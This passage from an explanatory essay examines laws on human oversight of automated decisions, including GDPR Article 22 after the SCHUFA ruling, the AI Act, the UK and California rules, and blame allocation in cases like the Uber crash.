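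A token human reviewer doesn't satisfy Article 22. Guidelines from European data protection authorities (2018) say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The law was less clear when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A person known in court as OQ was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. But a bank could reply that its staff had decided, and it couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

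The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so companies have to comply even if nobody invokes it.

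Under the judgment, what the decision follows in practice matters more than who formally makes it. But "almost all cases" measures only how often the decision agrees with the score. A lender whose officers reach the same view independently would need other evidence to show this, such as a record of their views from before they saw the score.

The CJEU didn't decide that SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, although Chiodo and colleagues describe SCHUFA as having done so. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to a court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law permits such scoring. Chiodo and colleagues also argue that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem through involved interaction, in which a person answers several questions that can change the result. That would work only if the answers often changed the result. If bank staff answered ten questions and still refused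 nearly everyone with a low score, they would be relying on the score just as strongly.

### The AI Act's overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output, while remaining aware of automation bias
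- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Baum and Laux classify this as a switch, since the overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision. They argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than one who rubber-stamps everything at a gate. The Act does include a gate for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

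A lender can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a trained overseer watches the lending software, understands it and can stop it at any time, but no one reviews individual refusals. Her oversight may be effective, but the refusals are still solely automated, so the lender also needs an exception under the GDPR.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that installs its software in November 2027 and never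 significantly changes its design could avoid these duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy" and now have to take measures to support its development. Training for the overseer is a separate requirement, but it may not be enough. Chiodo and colleagues cite Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. An officer with 11 seconds per file may know about the bias but not have time to resist it.

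### Complaints to platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform's software may remove a post by itself. If the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

The Act doesn't specify how much each person has to do. On the strictest reading, a person must consider every complaint, while a looser reading might let software propose outcomes that staff approve in batches. Platforms reported roughly 250,000 complaints a day for late 2025. Spending even two minutes on each would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Platforms can afford that, but they have a reason to prefer the looser reading, which would cost them less. Staff who approve outcomes in batches are also unlikely to notice the unusual facts that make a human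 appeal worthwhile.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it, and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement.

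The reform also means that organisations can now fully automate most significant decisions by default, as long as they tell people about it and let them make their case, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Organisations must still meet strict conditions before they fully automate a significant decision based on sensitive information, such as someone's health or ethnicity. The lender's 300 automatic refusals would probably be lawful in the UK with a working appeals process, whereas in the EU the lender would first have to show that an exception applies.

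The test of meaningful involvement now mostly determines who is entitled to these safeguards. Chiodo and colleagues report the UK regulator's advice that a reviewer should weigh and interpret the output before applying it. The hiring manager described earlier, who studied the candidates marked green but only glanced at those marked red, would pass the test for the first group and fail it for the second. The rejected candidates would be entitled to an appeal, but their employer might never tell them so because it believes a human made the decision.

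### California's two sets of rules

According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, state law requires California's privacy agency to regulate how businesses use automated decision technology, including people's rights to opt out and to get information. The resulting regulations apply when the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A business can stay outside them by involving a person who:

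- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- analyses it along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision.

Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology and generally let them opt out. It can skip the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. These regulations are unusually specific about the reviewer. An officer who can reverse a refusal but doesn't know what a score of 37 means wouldn't qualify as one.

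California's newer law, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers only firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). If the employer "primarily relies" on one, a person must corroborate the output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

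National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports a worker as chronically absent. If the worker's file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding to fire her. That article gives January 2027 as the law's starting date, but two others in the same publication give 1 July 2027.

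The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might claim that the software was only one factor and skip both the corroboration and the notice it owes the worker. Requiring corroboration is also risky, because a manager who searches a long personnel file for support will often find some.

The worker can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used, and the notice must name someone she can contact, but neither provision gives her a right to appeal. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law.

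SB 947 is narrow because an earlier version failed. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the 2025 bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed that bill partly because he thought it would burden employers who used harmless tools, and partly because the privacy agency's rules would overlap with it.

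### The moral crumple zone

These laws mostly place duties on organisations, but when something goes wrong, the human operator is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

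Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, and she had had nothing to do for the 19 minutes before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian, then spends 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
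| 1.5 | The software first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The software warns the operator and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The software hadn't been programmed to recognise a pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk. The time between its warning and the impact was about the minimum a person needs to react. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

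Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures into five categories:

1. The machine fails, as Uber's software did when it misclassified the pedestrian.
2. The process fails, for instance by warning the person too late or giving her no power to act.
3. The interface fails. When Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the message "fire" without an exact location, and a guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building.
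4. The person fails, through fatigue, bias, inattention or lack of courage.
5. Outside circumstances cause the failure. French fire alarms didn't notify the fire brigade automatically, and the employee on duty at Notre-Dame had to send someone to check first. The brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the system detected the fire.

The employee at Notre-Dame was on his third day of work. He made a mistake by calling his manager instead of the fire brigade, but someone else had decided to leave him unsupervised with a vague alarm.

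The categories came partly from one researcher's consultations with more than 25 AI startups. Developers repeatedly dismissed problems as human error and therefore not their responsibility. The categories help an investigator look for causes other than the operator, but they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the person should not take all the blame unless malicious or seriously negligent, and that designers should guard against even those cases. The Uber crash is a harder example than they suggest. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The late warning doesn't excuse the operator, because her job was to watch the road without waiting for one. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that the work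 produces. Chiodo and colleagues say that the law didn't hold the company accountable in any way, but Uber settled with members of the victim's family, though this left its responsibility undecided in court.

### The case for a named person

If everyone who contributed shares responsibility, nobody may end up taking it. The lender blames the software company, the software company blames the data, and both blame the officer who signed. A refused applicant needs somebody who can explain the decision and reopen it. A reviewer who has to answer for her decisions may also read the files more carefully. But she may instead avoid whichever mistake would embarrass her more, as the tennis umpires seem to have done.

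Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge part of this case and describe a trade-off they call unavoidable. When a person makes one decision at the end, it is fairly easy to see what she contributed. If she instead exchanges many questions and answers with the software, the record shows more of the process, but it is harder to tell which step caused an error.

Better records could reduce this problem by letting an investigator rerun the software with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the result changes. This test works less well when the new answer leads the software to ask a different question, because nobody knows what the person would have replied.

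The case for holding a named person responsible is stronger when that person has real power over the system. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and also give her final authority over its operation. British regulators can penalise a named senior manager at a bank who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. By the same reasoning, the lender would name the executive who set the officer's workload rather than the officer, who has 11 seconds per file.

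Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and others (2024): the person understands the system, can intervene effectively, has enough self-control to act on her judgement, and intends to do the job properly. By this standard, it is unfair to blame her for the result if her employer made the first two conditions impossible to meet, but not if she had all the necessary knowledge, time and power and chose to watch a video.

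Being answerable can also mean explaining an error, paying for it or being punished for it, and different parties may do each. The loan officer might explain a mistaken refusal and the lender might compensate the applicant, with punishment only if someone was careless. Employers are often liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the officer's main risks are discipline, a damaged reputation and, in extreme cases, prosecution.

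When nobody can tell whether the person or the software caused the harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Workers exposed to asbestos by several employers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, and could not prove whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Asbestos exposure can be estimated from years of work, but there is no such measure of how much a person and a program each influenced a decision. Proportionate liability also leaves the victim without full compensation if one company has gone bankrupt. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year so that a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible employer.

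### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency that could never justify jailing people on a risk score alone can adopt the score by saying that a judge makes the final decision. If the judge then follows a bad score, the agency can blame the judge.

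Some newer evidence supports the first part. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which many people failed to detect systematic bias in a hiring algorithm's output. Chiodo and colleagues also saw the second problem among the startups, whose developers placed a lot of hope in human oversight, which gave them a false sense of security about their products.

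One reply is that imperfect review can still prevent harm. In Michigan, fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong about half as often as unreviewed ones. But even if the review caused the whole difference, Green could answer that a system with so many false accusations should never have been used, and that the reviewers made the system easier to defend.

Another reply is that the law can require effective oversight, not just a human's presence. Baum and Laux make this argument for Article 14, and the SCHUFA judgment moved Article 22 in the same direction. Such rules meet Green's objection only if somebody tests whether the oversight works. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for "safe enough".

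A third reply is that a person may be there to give reasons or show respect, which she can do without catching many errors. But an agency that relies on this reply can't also present her as the safeguard against a faulty algorithm.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could proceed. This rightly puts the burden on the party that chose the system, but the review also has to compare the algorithm with the process it would replace. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of benefit claims, spending two years proving that a better system is safe would also harm people. The agency could shorten the wait by running the software alongside its caseworkers without acting on the results, and by planting errors to see how many the caseworkers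 catch.
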